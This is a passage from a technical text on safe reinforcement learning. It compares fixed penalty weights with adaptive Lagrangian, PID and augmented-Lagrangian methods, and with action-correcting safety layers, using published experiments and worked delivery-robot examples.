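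The third task was to reach an exit. Each level had a region of fragile green patterns, which usually collapsed or spread chaotically if the agent walked beside them, and a region of yellow patterns, which soon recovered from any disturbance. The safe route therefore led through the yellow region. Weights & Biases varied both λ and the discount factor, expecting that a larger discount factor might help agents find distant exits. The discount factor had only a weak effect on the score. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to take the yellow route. A larger penalty lowers the agent's reward more when it disturbs a green pattern, but gives it no information about which patterns are fragile.

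Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, used a task where an agent can be safe with little loss of return. A cart balances a pole and incurs a cost of 1 whenever the pole leans or swings too far. An agent trained without any safety measure had a return of 238 and incurred a cost on about 13% of its steps. Their own safe method had a return of 228, only 4% lower, with no violations. To demonstrate how awkward a penalty is to tune, they also trained agents on r − λc with penalties of different strengths. They argue that too small a penalty may leave the agent careless and that too large a one may make it too conservative to explore. Safety doesn't explain a loss much larger than 4% on this task, because an agent with such a loss has failed to learn a safe policy that earns nearly full return.

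### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran a far more thorough sweep in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In four, a small robot has to drive in circles, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a legged robot has to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. On each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the last, and repeated every setting with ten seeds.

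One run lasted 35 million time steps and took about 23 core-hours (hours of work for one processor core). The sweep for a single task took 250 runs and nearly 6,000 core-hours, or about 15 days on a 16-core machine. The whole study, including some further comparisons, took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost affect the policy equally strongly at λ = 1, whatever their units. Although this should have made it easier for one weight to suit many tasks, the best weight for a cost limit of 25 still ranged from 0.73 when pushing an object to 4.33 when pressing buttons. Tightening the limit to 10 tripled the best weight for pushing but raised the one for circling by only a third. None of these values can be copied into r − λc, because the rescaling factor changes as the gradients change during training.

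The weights also did not carry over between algorithms. The main experiments used PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. In a smaller trial on the circling task, with 15 weights and five seeds, another algorithm, SAC, produced a different return-cost curve, with less return for the same cost. A designer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to search for a suitable weight again.

The sweeps also show how strongly a given limit restricts the agent. Spoor and colleagues plot return against cost and measure this restriction by the slope, the extra return per unit of extra cost. In the circling task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so lowering the limit from 150 to 100 would lose little return. In the button task, the slope is roughly constant. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again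 above that.

The Hopper's second steep stretch is odd because randomising between policies would fill such a dent in the return-cost frontier. The measured curve therefore probably shows what PPO reached, with noise and smoothing included, rather than the true frontier. In the Hopper and pushing tasks, return also rose slightly as λ increased over some small ranges, which can't happen if training always finds the best policy. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing across very variable runs may explain these increases.

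They also describe the speed-limit tasks as more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their slopes are steeper. They attribute the difference to the different scales of return and cost, which makes the comparison rather weak. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make every slope ten times steeper without making the limit any stricter. Comparing slopes within one task avoids this problem.

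Spoor and colleagues then read off the best weight for each of two cost limits per task and trained ten new agents with it. They compared these with agents whose weight changed during training under one of two rules. Gradient ascent raises the weight, λ, while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. PID control, a method from engineering, also responds directly to the current size of the violation. The table gives average return, then average cost, over the last 5% of training. An asterisk marks a cost above the limit.

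| Task | Limit | Fixed weight λ | Return / cost, fixed | Return / cost, gradient ascent | Return / cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5* |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 23.8 / 25.5* | 22.8 / 25.5* | 24.7 / 30.8* |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 / 11.4* | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6* |
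| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7* | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 0.9 / 11.9* | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7* |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 5.0 / 28.1* | 4.4 / 25.4* | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6* |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 1,980 / 429* | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8* |
| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 4,334 / 410* | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418* |
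| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8* | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 4,023 / 506* | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

Changing the limit can greatly affect the return or leave it unchanged. With gradient ascent, raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return in the goal task. Raising it from 25 to 400 for the Hopper left the return at 1,683. A method tested at only one limit may therefore look better or worse than it would at another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at restrictive and less restrictive limits, and suggest 15 and 40 for the goal task and 5, 200 and 400 for the Hopper.

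The fixed weights often missed their targets, even though Spoor and colleagues chose them after 250 runs per task. Their average cost came within 20% of the limit in only 7 of the 16 cases, compared with 13 for gradient ascent and 10 for PID. Some weights made the agent far too cautious. Those chosen for a cost of 25 produced a cost of only 4.8 in the circling task and 14.1 in the button task. Spoor and colleagues attribute the button-task miss to the smoothing of the measured curve. Smoothing would be especially misleading if the true cost changes abruptly between neighbouring weights.

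The HalfCheetah result at a limit of 400 suggests that it sometimes does. The fixed weight had the highest return and an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation of the cost was 428, in a task where costs range only from 0 to about 1,000. Seven runs with almost no violations and three with costs near 940 would produce those figures. If the runs did split that way, about three in ten agents far exceeded the limit, and none had a cost near the average.

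Among methods whose average cost met the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven cases, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. No method met the limit of 25 in the goal task. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. They tested PID with only one group of settings, so their comparison doesn't show how it would perform if it were tuned separately. Some runs broke the limit even when the average met it, so they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

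### The crash rate that a reward accepts

A designer who tunes by hand may never work out what level of danger the final weights permit. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and corresponded with several of the teams that wrote them. All eight groups that described how they designed their reward had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the trained car drove acceptably.

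But the accepted level of danger can be calculated afterwards. Knox and colleagues compare three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. If the parked trip's return lies between the other two, there is some success probability p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the papers trained a car to cross intersections where it could not always see the traffic. The car lost 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and earned 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A successful trip then returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit loses 1 point. Solving for p gives

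p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Under this reward, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 trips for every crash, plus half of the trip that ends in it, so it covers about 5.56 trips × 0.02 km = 0.11 km per crash.

The trained car may well crash less often than that, and the best policy could be far safer, because the calculation gives the worst driving that still earns more reward than staying parked. How long the car will wait to avoid a crash is a more direct guide to its behaviour. A successful trip is worth 10.9 points more than a crash, so lowering the chance of a crash by one percentage point is worth 0.109 points, which is what the car loses by waiting 2.2 seconds. The car will therefore wait if a short wait removes most of the danger, but it will go once each further percentage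 point of reduction takes three seconds.

The same method shows that the weight is far below what an ordinary safety standard would require. The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 for driving and staying parked to be equally good at one collision per 1,000 km. Few people would arrive at that number by adjusting the weight until the car seemed to drive well.

This was one of the more cautious rewards. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could analyse, seven ranked driving halfway and then certainly crashing above staying parked, though one of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Even the strictest of the nine would tolerate a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The researchers had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but errors there would have to be enormous to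 account for such a large gap.

One reason to choose a low collision penalty is that an untrained agent facing a penalty of 90,000 will probably learn to stay parked, as the crossing robot did. Knox and colleagues accept this but object to letting a training aid determine how much danger is acceptable in the final policy. They suggest fixing the true collision weight first, then either starting from a competent policy or training with a smaller weight that rises to the true value. The designer can then distinguish the weight that expresses the safety requirement from those that only help the agent learn.

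Knox and colleagues also warn that hand-tuned weights may suit only the conditions they were tuned in. A designer might choose a weight after short trial runs and then train the final agent for much longer, or compare several algorithms using weights chosen for one of them, which would favour that algorithm. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how much harm such tuning does, but the different curves for PPO and SAC in Spoor and colleagues' trial make the concern plausible.

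### When a fixed weight is good enough

Fixed weights still have advantages, because they work with ordinary training code and don't add a second quantity to update during training that might oscillate or diverge. Ramirez and colleagues concede that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result, and that constrained methods can need settings of their own. But they argue that constrained methods add little computation per run, about 5% in their probability task and under 2% in the sparsity task, while a fixed weight may take many runs to find. In the probability task, the adaptive method met the 70% target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

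Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that fixed weights make training more stable. In their tests, methods that adjusted λ during training oscillated and were sensitive to how fast λ changed. Their method used a fixed weight of 5 on all six tasks, and its learning curves were almost identical for all weights that were large enough. On a running robot with a speed limit, this penalty alone cut the share of steps with a violation from 95% to 5%. Adding a second stage, which corrects each action before the agent takes it, reduced it to below 1%.

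Their penalty, however, was a hinge on predicted cost, so any sufficiently large weight would work. The weight in r − λc can be too small or too large. The stability of a hinge penalty with a fixed weight is therefore a good argument for keeping a weight fixed, but it doesn't make the weight in r − λc easier to find.

That problem disappears if the designer already knows how much task reward a given gain in safety is worth. Knox and colleagues propose writing the reward for driving in money, so that fuel, delays, repairs and injuries are all measured in the same unit. Governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020, which makes it worth $11.60 to lower one person's risk of dying by one in a million. People would dispute some prices, and passenger comfort or the cost of breaking a law would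 be hard to put in dollars. But they could have those disputes before training, and the designer would not need to change the prices if an agent learned badly.

A sweep may also be worth running if many later decisions depend on it. Spoor and colleagues offer their curves as a guide to choosing weights for the same tasks, and one sweep covers every limit within its range. But a sweep rarely saves computing time. Theirs took 250 runs per task, while each adaptive rule took ten runs per limit, so the sweep takes fewer runs only if someone trains for more than 25 different limits. It may be more useful for choosing the limit itself. A warehouse owner who can see that allowing twice as many collisions would hardly speed up deliveries has good reason to set the stricter limit.

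## Adjusting the weight automatically during training

Once the owner has chosen a limit, an algorithm can search for the weight λ during a single training run, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. The algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting λ a learned price of violation.

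### The update rule

The rule comes from the Lagrangian, a function that combines the return with the excess over the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The highest value of L at a given λ is D(λ), the upper bound used earlier to define the duality gap, and the algorithm looks for the λ with the lowest bound. For a fixed policy, L changes with λ at the rate −(J_c(π) − d), so the algorithm lowers L by updating λ as follows:

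λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

The step size η determines how fast the weight moves. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward collisions.

In each training iteration, the agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate J_c. The algorithm then updates λ with the formula above and uses the new λ to update the policy on r − λc. The policy update needs little new code. PPO, for example, estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than usual in that state. The constrained version subtracts λ times the action's advantage in cost from its advantage in return.

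The cost estimate is noisy. If the delivery robot averages 0.10 collisions per delivery, a batch of 100 deliveries typically gives an estimate between 0.07 and 0.13. With η = 12, that error alone moves λ by about 0.4 at each update.

### The Lagrangian saddle point

If training succeeds, it ends at a policy π* and a weight λ* that satisfy

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ)

for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0. This pair is the Lagrangian saddle point. The left inequality means that no other policy scores higher at λ*. The right one means that no other weight lowers L for π*, which is possible only if π* respects the limit. If it didn't, raising λ would lower L without end.

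For the robot with a limit of 0.10, the pair is the one-third mixture of Fast and Careful together with λ = 20. The mixture has no excess, so its L is 8 at any weight. At λ = 20, Fast and Careful each have an L of 8 and Idle has an L of 2, so no policy does better than the mixture.

At a saddle point of the landscape, a function also rises in some directions and falls in others. In the yard-crossing example, however, one learner controlled both the attempts and the skill, so stopping there was a failure because it could have raised its score by changing them together. In the Lagrangian case, training adjusts the policy to raise L and the weight to lower it. At the saddle point, changing the policy alone cannot raise L and changing the weight alone cannot lower it, so neither needs to change.

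### A weight that never settles

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 12, and the robot always switches immediately to the best policy for the current weight. Fast exceeds the limit by 0.10 collisions, so each update with Fast raises λ by 1.2. Careful is 0.05 below the limit, so each update with Careful lowers λ by 0.6.

| Update | λ | Best policy | Excess collisions | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.10 | 1.2 |
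| 17 | 19.2 | Fast | 0.10 | 20.4 |
| 18 | 20.4 | Careful | −0.05 | 19.8 |
| 19 | 19.8 | Fast | 0.10 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 21.0 | Careful | −0.05 | 20.4 |
| 21 | 20.4 | Careful | −0.05 | 19.8 |

From update 19 onwards, the same three updates repeat. Over each cycle, the robot takes Fast one third of the time and averages 0.10 collisions and a return of 8. These figures match the constrained solution, but no single policy in the cycle achieves them.

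The average has to approach the limit because λ keeps a running total of the excesses. As long as λ never reaches zero from above, the average excess over N updates is

(final λ − starting λ)/(ηN)

Since λ stays below about 21 here, the average excess is at most 0.018 after 100 updates and 0.0018 after 1,000. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove a similar bound for a capped weight. They note that the bound guarantees nothing about any single policy or episode.

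An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and ships the latest policy therefore has a one-in-three chance of shipping Fast, which causes twice the permitted collisions. To get the constrained solution, they would have to save recent policies and let the robot pick one at random before each delivery. Published averages can hide this problem. Spoor and colleagues averaged costs over the last 5% of training, so a figure just under the limit could come from policies that alternated between well above and well below it.

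### Oscillation and how to damp it

A neural network changes gradually, which makes the oscillation slower. Suppose the policy has one parameter p, the share of trips on which the robot takes Fast rather than Careful. Its return is 7 + 3p and its cost is 0.05 + 0.15p, so the slope of L with respect to p is 3 − 0.15λ. Each update adds 0.1 times this slope to p, keeping p between 0 and 1, while η stays at 12.

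If p starts at 1, it stays there until λ passes 20. Then p begins to fall, but λ keeps rising until p reaches one third. By then λ is well above 20, so p keeps falling. After this first overshoot, p swings between about 0 and two thirds, and λ between about 16 and 24, with a full cycle about every 38 updates. The swings don't die out because the slope for p depends only on λ, so nothing slows p down as it passes one third.

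On a smooth, curved frontier, each extra collision adds less return than the last, which damps the swings. If the weight also changes slowly enough relative to the policy, it causes no oscillation. Early methods relied on this difference in speed, including reward constrained policy optimisation (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018). According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), that method puts the penalty into the reward, updates its components at different speeds and has a convergence guarantee. Paternain and colleagues explain that proofs of this kind treat the weight as constant while the policy learns. But a slow weight can't remove the jumps in the table above, because the policy there already adapts fully to each λ.

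The version that became a standard baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the update rule. Ray, Achiam and Amodei helped to popularise it in 2019 through their work on Safety Gym. A year later, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced its oscillations to the kind of feedback it uses. In control engineering, a controller that responds only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and such controllers tend to overshoot. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to its trend:

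λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × change in excess)

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is essentially the original rule with K_I in place of η. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 100 to the gradual example raises the penalty by 10 points as soon as the excess reaches 0.10, and the extra penalty disappears when the excess does. The swings then shrink by about 12% per update, p settles at one third, and the last policy meets the limit without averaging. The derivative term raises the penalty while collisions are increasing, even if they are still below the limit.

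Stooke and colleagues reported that their PID method achieved the best results on Safety Gym at the time and was less sensitive to settings. Spoor and colleagues later found less favourable results for PID, but they tested only one set of PID settings.

Theorists have also published guarantees about the last policy instead of the average (Ding and colleagues, 2023; Montenegro and colleagues, 2024). Both results use regularisation, which adds a curved term to the problem. The curvature damps the oscillation much as a curved frontier does, but it can also shift the solution slightly.

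### When the weight overshoots

The running total can make λ too large if the policy is slow to improve. If the robot needs 120 updates to learn to drive carefully, λ reaches 144 by then, which is high enough to make Idle the best policy. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes this rapid growth when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. It proposes replacing the sum of past excesses with a weighted average that gradually reduces the weight of older ones.

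When the excess is zero, a running total of past excesses can stay at 20, but a weighted average that forgets old excesses eventually falls to zero. With the average, the penalty can therefore stay at 20 only if an excess of 20/(K_P + K_I) remains. If K_P and K_I add up to 1,000, the robot would settle at 0.12 collisions instead of 0.10.

An adaptive weight has one clear advantage over a fixed one when an agent becomes over-cautious. In the crossing example, a fixed λ of 16 left the robot standing still with a skill of 0.49. A robot that stands still has no failures, so an adaptive λ would fall. Once λ dropped below 9.6, trying to cross would be worthwhile again at that skill, and the robot could continue learning.

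The robot can escape this way only if the limit is above zero. If the designer allows no failures, a robot that never attempts the crossing has an excess of zero, so λ stays the same and the robot remains stuck. Even with a positive limit, recovery can be slow once a robot controlled by a neural network almost never attempts the crossing.

### Learned and hand-set weights in a navigation task

Paternain and colleagues compared learned weights with fixed ones in a simulated navigation task. An agent had to cross a square area to a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with a probability of at least 0.999. Each obstacle had its own weight. After about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, the average probability met the requirement for all five.

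The learned weight was lowest (1.128) for a round obstacle that was easy to drive around and highest (2.835) for a rectangle close to the goal. When the researchers removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent, the reward rose most without the rectangle and least without the round obstacle. The learned weights therefore showed how much each safety requirement reduced task performance, which hand-picked weights would not do.

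They then trained agents with one fixed weight for all the obstacles. The agent trained with a weight of 1.128 failed to meet the safety requirement, while the one trained with 2.835 was safe but earned less reward than the agent with learned weights.

This shows that the obstacles needed different weights, but not whether changing the weights during training also helped. Training with each obstacle's weight fixed at its own learned value would have tested that. A designer would still need the adaptive run, or a search over five weights at once, to find those values.

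The final policy was safer than required. Paternain and colleagues attribute this to updating the policy and weights together instead of training the policy fully for each set of weights. Their step sizes were 0.1 for the policy and 0.05 for the weights, although the theory assumes that the policy learns much faster than the weights change. Training still worked because the task was simple enough.

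### Recalculating the weight from each batch

Recent papers disagree about the main cause of the instability. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to the shape of the optimisation problem used to set the weight. For a fixed policy, the weight that minimises L is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as possible if the cost is above it. The usual update moves the weight towards one of these extremes, then reverses when the policy crosses the limit.

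Their method adds a curved term and calculates a new λ from each batch, without a running total. If every episode has the same cost c, the formula reduces to

λ = β(2c − d)

with a minimum of 0 and a cap of 10. The penalty therefore begins at half the limit and grows steadily from there. The full formula gives extra weight to the costs of episodes with a high penalised return.

They compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian on two walking robots, Ant and Walker2d, with a cost limit of 25. The share of training updates above the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7% for Ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% for Walker2d, while the weight moved about ten times as much per update. Keeping the cost steady therefore doesn't require a steady weight, and may even depend on a weight that responds quickly.

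Part of the improvement comes from targeting a lower cost. On Ant, the final cost was 19.7 with the new method and 22.5 with PPO-Lagrangian, with nearly equal returns of about 3,200. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 20 would have been a useful comparison, because it might also have exceeded 25 less often. But starting the penalty early was not enough by itself. A variant whose penalty always began at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates.

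Because the method keeps no running total, nothing brings the cost exactly to the limit. In the simplified formula, a task that needs a weight of λ settles at a cost of (d + λ/β)/2. With the limit d at 25 and β at its default of 0.1, the cost is below the limit only if λ is under 2.5. Yu and colleagues varied β on Ant and always ended with a cost below 25, but they tested only values of 0.1 and above, and smaller values are more likely to break the limit.

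They also tested the method on HASARD, a set of tasks in which agents act on first-person images. Only their method kept its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings. In the easiest version of one task, Armament Burden, it earned 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID control. But PPO without a safety measure earned only 9.7. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have missed a better policy that the new method found. This gain therefore comes from better learning and is little evidence of how well the method balances reward against safety.

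In the same experiments, a simple penalty was too strong in one environment and too weak in another. PPOCost, which deducts cost from the reward, earned a reward of only 0.01 with a cost of 0.02 in the hardest version of Remedy Rush, so it was no longer doing the task. PID control earned 13.5 there with a cost of 5.1, just over the limit of 5. In the hardest version of Detonator's Dilemma, PPOCost earned 50 but had a cost of 19.8, about four times the limit.

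### Adding a squared penalty

Other recent methods use the augmented Lagrangian, a technique from the 1960s. It adds a squared term to the penalty. Near the limit, the score becomes

J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (ρ/2)(J_c − d)²

The slope of the total penalty with respect to cost is λ + ρ(J_c − d), so the squared term has the same effect as a proportional term with K_P = ρ. It raises the penalty as soon as the cost rises, before λ has adjusted.

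The squared term can also make a policy optimal when no fixed λ could. Middle, the deterministic policy with a return of 7.8 and exactly 0.10 collisions, always scored below Fast or Careful under a fixed weight. With λ = 20 and ρ = 200, Middle still scores 7.8 because its excess is zero, but Careful drops from 8 to 7.75 and Fast from 8 to 7. At this λ, any ρ above 160 makes Middle the best deterministic policy, which is useful to an engineer who has to ship a single fixed design. If the robot may mix routes and the algorithm squares the average excess over all deliveries, the one-third mixture is still best, with a score of 8.

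Zhang and colleagues use the squared penalty in a method that gives each state its own weight. They argue that one weight for the whole environment makes an agent too cautious in safe places and too careless in dangerous ones. Since there are too many states to store a weight for each, a neural network computes the weight from the state.

They blame the oscillation on the weight's delayed response to changes in the policy, a delay that a network makes worse. Raising the weight at a blind corner may also raise it in the open corridor nearby, because a network tends to give similar states similar weights. As the policy changes, the agent may stop visiting a hazard, and the network can then lose the weight it learned there. Their method calculates a target weight for each sampled state and trains the network to match it, instead of adjusting the network's parameters directly in proportion to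 the violation.

They tested this on eight simulated tasks with five seeds each. The learning curves were steadier than those of an earlier multiplier network, and the method had the best overall combination of return and cost. Replacing the target-matching step with ordinary gradient ascent increased the oscillations, which supports their explanation of how the network contributes to the problem. The learned weights also made physical sense, rising around an obstacle as the agent moved faster and needed more room to brake.

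The convergence proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy and that cost is a convex one. Neither assumption is likely to hold for neural networks.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the squared penalty to diffusion policies, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into an action. A diffusion policy can give high probability to quite different actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The more common Gaussian policy centres its actions on a single average, which here might lead straight into the obstacle.

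They attribute the instability to an uneven Lagrangian with many false optima, combined with poor estimates of future cost early in training. These errors cause λ to fluctuate, and each fluctuation changes the probabilities of all the actions. The squared term makes the Lagrangian smoother near the limit. They illustrate this with a mobile robot after 100 training episodes.

According to their theorem, the squared term leaves the optimal policy's distribution unchanged. But their formula squares each action's excess separately, so the scores stay the same only for actions whose expected cost equals the limit. In the robot example, this version of the penalty moves the preference from Fast and Careful to Middle, which may be desirable.

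Simsir and colleagues provide some independent evidence for Cheng and colleagues' claim that using the plain Lagrangian in a diffusion policy can destabilise training. When they applied λ directly to the choice of actions in their own diffusion policies, returns collapsed on two navigation tasks and recovered only partially on one of them. On a running robot, however, the direct penalty kept returns higher, with a cost near the limit.

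They also ran Cheng and colleagues' released code and found that it included the Lagrangian as an extra training term that the paper doesn't describe. Without that term, the agent learned nothing useful in their reproduction. The squared penalty may therefore not be the only reason for the published results.

### What the designer still chooses

With an adaptive rule, the designer no longer has to reset the weight by hand when the scale of the rewards changes. If someone multiplies all the delivery robot's task rewards by ten, the required weight becomes 200, and the rule will move towards it. With η = 12, however, getting there will take 167 updates instead of 17. A method proposed by Stooke and colleagues addresses this delay by making their controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

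Researchers still set several numbers by hand in recent experiments. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline combines SAC with the ordinary update rule, here with the settings Simsir and colleagues used.

| Method | Limit | Setting for how λ responds | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | 0.999 probability of safety per obstacle | Step size 0.05 | None |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Cost of 25 | Learning rate 0.00001 or 0.0001 | 100 |
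| Simsir and colleagues | Cost of 25 | Step size from 0.002 to 0.12 | 10 |
| Yu and colleagues | Cost of 5, 25 or 50 | β = 0.1 | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tolerance of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.00001, with an update every 200 policy steps | 5, on ρ |

Only the limit should come from the designer, because it is the safety requirement. The other numbers affect how training reaches that limit, and sometimes whether it does. If λ starts at 0 and each batch has 100 deliveries, the robot causes 340 collisions in its first 17 updates, twice what the limit would allow. These collisions are harmless in a simulator. On a real robot, a higher starting weight would be safer, though it might make learning to drive harder.

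A cap prevents extreme overshoot, but it must be above the weight that the task needs. With a cap of 10, the delivery robot would never stop taking Fast. A cap between 20 and 140 would let the robot meet the limit and would prevent Idle from becoming the best policy. That range is wide, but finding it requires some of the same knowledge as choosing a fixed weight.

The step size can need as much tuning as the weight it replaces. Simsir and colleagues report that the step size for λ transferred less well between tasks than any of their other settings. It was 0.005 for driving in circles and 0.055 for a car that had to reach goals. Their penalty multiplies λ by a second hand-set number and by a prediction of how soon the agent will next incur a cost, so the step size times the second number determines how fast the actual penalty changes. That product varied more than a thousandfold across their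 ten tasks, probably in part because the tasks had different reward scales.

The policy's learning rate also matters. On PointGoal1, where a small robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, Simsir and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian worked with a policy learning rate of 0.000005. Raising it to 0.0003, the value they used for robots that run, reduced the return to almost zero. This was a check on a baseline rather than a controlled study, so it doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that making the policy learn faster, as the theory of separate speeds recommends, can ruin training.

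Simsir and colleagues found another failure in the same baseline, in the cost critic, the network that estimates future cost. The true value had to be between 0 and 100, but the estimate fell to about −800 and the return collapsed. The policy was learning to choose actions with the lowest estimated cost, and nothing stopped the estimates from becoming negative. A negative cost multiplied by λ acts as a bonus, so a larger weight would have made the error more attractive to the policy. The researchers fixed this by preventing the estimate from going below zero.

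## Keeping the safety rule outside the reward

A penalty influences the agent only through the reward, whether a designer sets the weight or an algorithm adjusts it. Two other approaches leave the task reward unchanged. One corrects an unsafe action before the agent carries it out, and the other restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. If penalties were the only reason that safe agents perform worse on their tasks, both approaches should eliminate the drop in performance.

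### Correcting the action

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent that never breaks a limit, even early in training. A penalty can't achieve that, because the agent has to break the limit many times before it learns not to.

Their rule limits a measurable quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, at every step rather than on average. A small neural network learns from logged data how strongly actions affect that quantity in each state. Its output g predicts what a proposed action a will do:

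next value ≈ current value + g · a

If the prediction exceeds the limit, a safety layer replaces a with the nearest action that brings the prediction back to the limit:

safe action = a − [excess/(g · g)] g

Suppose a robot is 0.8 metres along a corridor and must not pass 0.9. It proposes a speed of 1, and g is 0.2, so the predicted position is 1.0 and the excess is 0.1. The correction is (0.1/0.04) × 0.2 = 0.5, so the robot moves at half the proposed speed and stops at 0.9.

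This takes three lines of code and has no penalty weight, but it assumes that only one limit matters at a time. That is reasonable for an object that is usually close to just one wall. Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network, but it gave no exact formula for the correction. They had to search for each safe action numerically, using a penalty for every limit, each with a weight to tune.

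### Penalties near the boundary

They compared the layer with ordinary penalties in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one or three dimensions, to keep it near a moving target inside a region 1 unit wide. In the other two, it controlled the thrust of a spaceship that had to reach a target between two parallel walls or inside a diamond of four walls. An episode ended if the ball crossed the boundary of its region or the ship's bow touched a wall.

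The agent received a penalty whenever it came within a set margin of the boundary. The penalty was −1 for the ball, whose reward was at most 1 per step, and −1,000 for the spaceship, whose only reward was 1,000 points for reaching the target. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23, with ten seeds each. Many episodes ended in violations at every margin. The number of violations showed no clear trend as the margin grew, and the best margin differed from task to task.

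Even so, the best margin improved on training without a penalty in both ball tasks. In both spaceship tasks, the penalty made results worse, with highly negative returns. The spaceship's task reward is never negative, so these returns must include the penalties and don't show how often the ship reached its target. But the penalty was probably far too large. Two steps inside the margin subtracted more than reaching the target could add, and the widest margin covered 46% of the corridor. The search varied only the margin, so a smaller penalty might have worked better.

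With the safety layer, none of the ten seeds had a violation in any task. The agent also learned faster and earned higher returns, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only one that learned to reach the target. Without the layer, episodes kept ending at the walls before the ship found the target. The safety rule improved task performance here by keeping the agent exploring.

The count of zero covers only reinforcement learning. To train the predictor, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending any episode that crossed a boundary. In a real plant, the data might come from existing logs, with a conservative backup controller taking over near the limits. The layer also needed its own margin, because it predicts only one step ahead and a moving spaceship can't stop immediately. It began correcting actions when the ball was 0.1 from the edge or the spaceship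 was 0.05 from the walls.

### Safety filters during training

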